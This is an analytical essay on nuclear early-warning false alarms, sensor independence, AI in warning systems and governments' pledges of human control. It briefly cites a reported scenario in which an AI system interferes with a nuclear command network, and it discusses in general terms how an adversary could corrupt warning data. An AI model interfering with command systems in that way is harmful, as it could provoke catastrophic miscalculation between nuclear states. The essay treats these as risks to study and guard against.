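The United States kept the option of launching before any warhead arrived. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that this could leave less than 20 minutes to decide whether to launch. Russia's published doctrine has also mentioned the option since 2020. Podvig thinks that mentioning it may be meant partly to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the underlying procedure has probably not changed much.

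### Four false alarms

None of the four best-known false alarms was deliberate spoofing.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that someone had inadvertently fed data from a test scenario into the live warning computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, says that test software transferred its simulated attack to the regular display, not that an employee loaded the wrong tape, as newspapers had reported. It adds that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch.

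Checks against sensor data ended this alarm. Neither the satellites nor the radars showed any sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that the warning centre checked with the radar sites, and that officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. In a well-known story from Robert Gates's memoirs, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from telephoning the president. The story is second-hand and may not be accurate, since its figure of 2,200 missiles does not match the 1,400 in records the National Security Archive later published.

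At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alarm was caused by a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

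Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any expected attack pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The same thing happened three days later while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter on 7 June that engineers could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, but the contractor and NORAD's engineers blamed it in a later analysis. NORAD changed the format of the test message and added a display of what it was sending out. Until then, it could not see what the other command posts were receiving.

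The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was a classification error. A computer reported that an early-warning satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misinterpreted the satellite's signal in difficult lighting conditions. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. He could also look at the satellites' images, which did not confirm the launches. He knew the system was new and had given false alarms before, and he did not expect a real American attack to consist of a few missiles.

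Podvig thinks the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger. He argues that Petrov's judgement helped, but that the higher command centres would probably have recognised the mistake without it, and would probably have done no more than issue the preliminary command. His account of the procedure seems persuasive, but the evidence comes largely from memoirs and interviews, and nobody has tested how Soviet leaders would have behaved in a less favourable case.

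The alarm of 25 January 1995 began when a Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket rising from northern Norway. The rocket was carrying instruments for studying the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much bigger than any previously launched from the site. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase" to talk to his commanders, but Podvig doubts it, because no disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals. It is unclear who dismissed the alarm or when. No account suggests that Russia took even the preliminary step towards a launch.

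In January 1978 a Soviet commander showing a radar to a visiting official ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and the simulated attack from China reached the General Staff. An army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to hit. On 3 October 1979 an American radar misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* probably describes this alarm. Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

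Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because people had evaluated the data correctly at every step. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites, argues that the same alarms could have been much more dangerous during a crisis, or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. Such a coincidence was plausible, since one of the four threat assessment conferences took place in March 1980 because a Soviet training launch briefly appeared to be heading for the United States.

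### What a single alarm means

Petrov was right to be suspicious of his computer even if he thought it was fairly reliable. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an attack after an alarm is

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001,

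or about 0.1 per cent. Over a million days, or roughly 2,700 years, the sensor would give about 1,000 false alarms and see one attack.

Now add a second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first. Both give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, and both detect a real attack 98 per cent of the time. A double alarm is therefore about as likely to be real as false:

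0.98 / (0.98 + 1) ≈ 50 per cent.

The second sensor raises the probability by a factor of 500, which is why two kinds of sensor are so valuable. But this gain depends almost entirely on their false alarms being independent. The table shows what happens if the second sensor is more likely to give a false alarm when the first one does.

| Chance that the second sensor repeats a false alarm | Chance that a double alarm is a real attack |
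|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

If both sensors send their data through the same faulty software, the second sensor may add nothing, as in the bottom row. A coordinated deception has the same effect. If there is one chance in 100,000 on any day that someone deceives both sensors at once, a double alarm has only about an 8 per cent chance of being real. A third sensor will not help much if the deception covers that one too.

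These numbers are illustrative, and the real system could be better or worse. A warning centre can rule out most coincidences by requiring the two alarms to agree about the time and place of the launch. If false alarms occur at random times of day, two on the same day will fall within ten minutes of each other only about one time in 72. Requiring the alarms to be that close together would raise the 50 per cent to about 99 per cent. But four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is a rate about seven times as high as the false alarm rate in the example.

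The chance of an attack also changes. If it rises to one in 1,000 during a crisis, a single alarm from the same sensor means a 50 per cent chance of attack instead of 0.1 per cent. Officers would be right to take the alarm more seriously, but they would also be easier to deceive, because half the alarms that looked credible would still be false.

### Faking an attack and hiding one

An attacker might want to create a false warning or hide a real launch. A nuclear rival that created a false warning would risk a nuclear strike on itself, so doing so makes more sense for a third party, whether a government or a terrorist group, that wants two other countries to fight. A rival might also create a minor false warning to see how the other side reacts or to make it lose confidence in its sensors, though that would be reckless.

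A false alarm in one country can trigger real military preparations that another country detects. If American bombers start their engines and command aircraft take off, Soviet or Russian intelligence may notice and accurately report it. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether this could set off a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, one official would not promise that it couldn't, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

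Hiding a launch would mainly appeal to a state planning to strike first. A few minutes of doubt might be enough if its missiles could destroy command posts or bombers before they received orders. Requiring two sensors to agree makes a launch easier to hide, because blinding either one prevents confirmation, whereas faking an attack means deceiving both. A country willing to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating has less to fear from either kind of deception.

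An attacker could also use false warnings to hide a real one. Hart and Goldwater raised this possibility after finding "an air of confusion" at the command posts in June 1980. The controllers had dealt well with bad data, but they might not have dealt as well with a real attack that followed it. In the example above, if deception raised the rate of false alarms from one in 1,000 days to one in ten days, the probability that a single alarm was real would fall from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent. The attacker would be relying on officers to ignore alarms because they were almost always false.

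Spoofing the sensors would be difficult because the satellites would have to register the heat of launches in plausible places, and the radars would have to register objects on matching paths several minutes later. An attacker could avoid this problem by corrupting the data after it leaves the sensors. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show what such corruption might look like, since the sensors were working properly and the false information entered further along. GAO counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in the system, which would make it hard to check thoroughly.

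An intrusion would probably be harder to recognise than the faulty chip, because the intruder could show the same plausible numbers to every command post. The 1979 alarm is a better guide to such an intrusion, since the test data represented a realistic attack. Officers dismissed that alarm by checking the sensor data through a separate route. In 1980 the satellites and one of the newer radars sent their data directly to all four command posts, but the other radars reported only to NORAD. After the June alarms, the command centres kept a secure telephone line open to override false computer warnings, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. An intruder would then have had to compromise the computers, the direct feeds and the officers' telephone conversation.

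Using different software at each command post also makes a shared error less likely, but it can lead the posts to disagree. In 1986 GAO warned that NORAD's computers processed data differently from those at the other command posts, so they could show different sizes for the same attack. Some disagreement is useful, and in June 1980 it was one of the clues that the warning was false, but it helps only if officers have decided beforehand what to do when the screens differ.

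Governments would also have to work out who was responsible for an intrusion. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes a case in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, leaving Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge the other's intentions. The victim might see the intrusion as preparation for an attack, even if nobody had ordered one.

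### What AI could improve

FAS (2025), reporting on a series of expert workshops, found that militaries have integrated AI into parts of nuclear command systems, mainly for early warning and signal processing. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission because they help interpret vast streams of data. That statement covers much more than missile warning, and it does not show how much any launch warning depends on a learned classifier.

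Better software could reduce both kinds of error and give leaders more time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) argues that AI could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning, if governments use it properly. In the example above, software that cut false alarms to one in 10,000 days would raise the probability that a single alarm is real from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. It might also notice inconsistencies faster than a person could. But the most useful check in June 1980 would have been to compare NORAD's messages with the sensors' data, which does not require machine learning.

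AI can save only a limited amount of time, because it can fuse, process and present data more quickly but cannot make a radar detect a missile before it rises above the horizon. Whether leaders benefit depends on how the military uses those minutes. Kimball fears that faster processing will speed up operations and leave people less opportunity to supervise decisions.

Fusion could also weaken the check that two sensors provide. If one neural network combines the infrared and radar data into a single probability of attack, a flaw in the network affects everything the officer sees, and an adversarial example or a corrupted update might exploit it. It would be safer to classify each sensor's data separately, with software built by different teams, and show officers both results. This loses some accuracy but preserves the independence on which the 50 per cent in the example depends.

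### Trusting a better machine too much

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a computer's answer even when they have good reason to doubt it. Soviet experience suggests that unreliable machines partly protect against it. Podvig lists the warning system's poor reputation among the factors that reduced the danger, because operators expected malfunctions. In the mid-1970s, a fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one recognised the mistake and did not carry out the order.

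More reliable software could be less of an improvement than it appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives 100 false alarms and its operators catch 99 per cent of them, so one gets through. A better system gives only ten, but its operators have learned to trust it and catch only 90 per cent, so one still gets through. A warning system should still be reliable, since distrustful operators could dismiss a real attack, but engineers have to test the operators and the software together.

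Operators also need evidence they can check a warning against. Petrov could compare the computer's answer with the satellites' images, but a neural network's confidence score gives little indication of why it might be wrong. Participants in the FAS workshops were less worried about AI results that people have time to validate than about results that nobody can validate before a rapid decision. Launch warning can easily involve the second kind, especially when missiles are launched from submarines close to the coast.

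These errors are hard to find beforehand because engineers have no recordings of a large nuclear attack. The past false alarms also came from conditions that would probably have been rare in any training data, such as unusual lighting in 1983 and an unusually large Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Norway had announced the 1995 launch, but even a perfect classifier of radar echoes could not have found that information in the echoes. Connecting warning software to launch notices is a modest improvement that might help more than a better neural network, though an attacker could announce a harmless launch as cover for an attack.

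*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that AI can help with tasks such as predictive maintenance but argues that some of its risks are inherent in machine learning. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also considers non-nuclear weapons that use AI, and how secure a country's retaliatory forces would be. Both matter for warning because a government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has more reason to act on an unconfirmed alarm.

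Horowitz (2026) points out that most predictions of disaster assume governments will respond badly to uncertainty about AI. Leaders might instead become more cautious about where they use algorithms, including in early warning. That is plausible, and the Soviet decision to wait for explosions is a precedent for designing procedures around an unreliable system. But the Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough of its missiles to survive, and not every nuclear state can expect the same.

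### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises differ in how much they cover.

| Date | Commitment | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Joint document by France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions |
| November 2024 | Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
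| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| November 2026 | Understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi, as described by a US official | Military decisions that use AI |

The 2022 wording comes closest to covering launch warning, because a warning informs the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes it as the long-standing policy of France and the United Kingdom. By contrast, the 2024 statement would allow software to do all the detecting and assessing of an attack, as long as a person made the final decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi found this easy to agree on because neither would have considered letting AI decide anyway. War on the Rocks' *When the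 world's at stake* argues that ruling out a launch decided by AI does little to prevent an unintended launch.

The UN resolution goes further by demanding human control and oversight of the whole command system, including any part that uses AI. It lists malfunction, intrusion and automation bias among the dangers. It does not mention early warning, though many experts count that as part of the command system. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, and every nuclear weapons state either opposed this one or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). The United Nations recorded a committee vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against.

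The newest understanding is the least clear. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from examining the raw data to pressing a button. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how it will work.

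More detailed agreements may be possible. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have disavowed launch decisions by AI without making formal commitments, but suggests AI may be a more promising subject for cooperation than traditional arms control. The last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. A useful agreement on warning would have to cover what happens before a leader makes a decision. For example, governments could promise not to report an alarm to a leader as confirmed unless two sensors have detected the attack and separate software has processed the data from each. Outsiders could hardly verify this, since they would have to inspect highly secret computers, but each country would benefit from following the rule even if its rivals did not.

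Without such a rule, a government could keep all of these promises and still depend heavily on software. Russia's doctrine allows a nuclear response to "reliable data" about a missile launch. A person may have to give the order, but the promises do not limit how much that person may rely on a classifier to judge whether the data are reliable.
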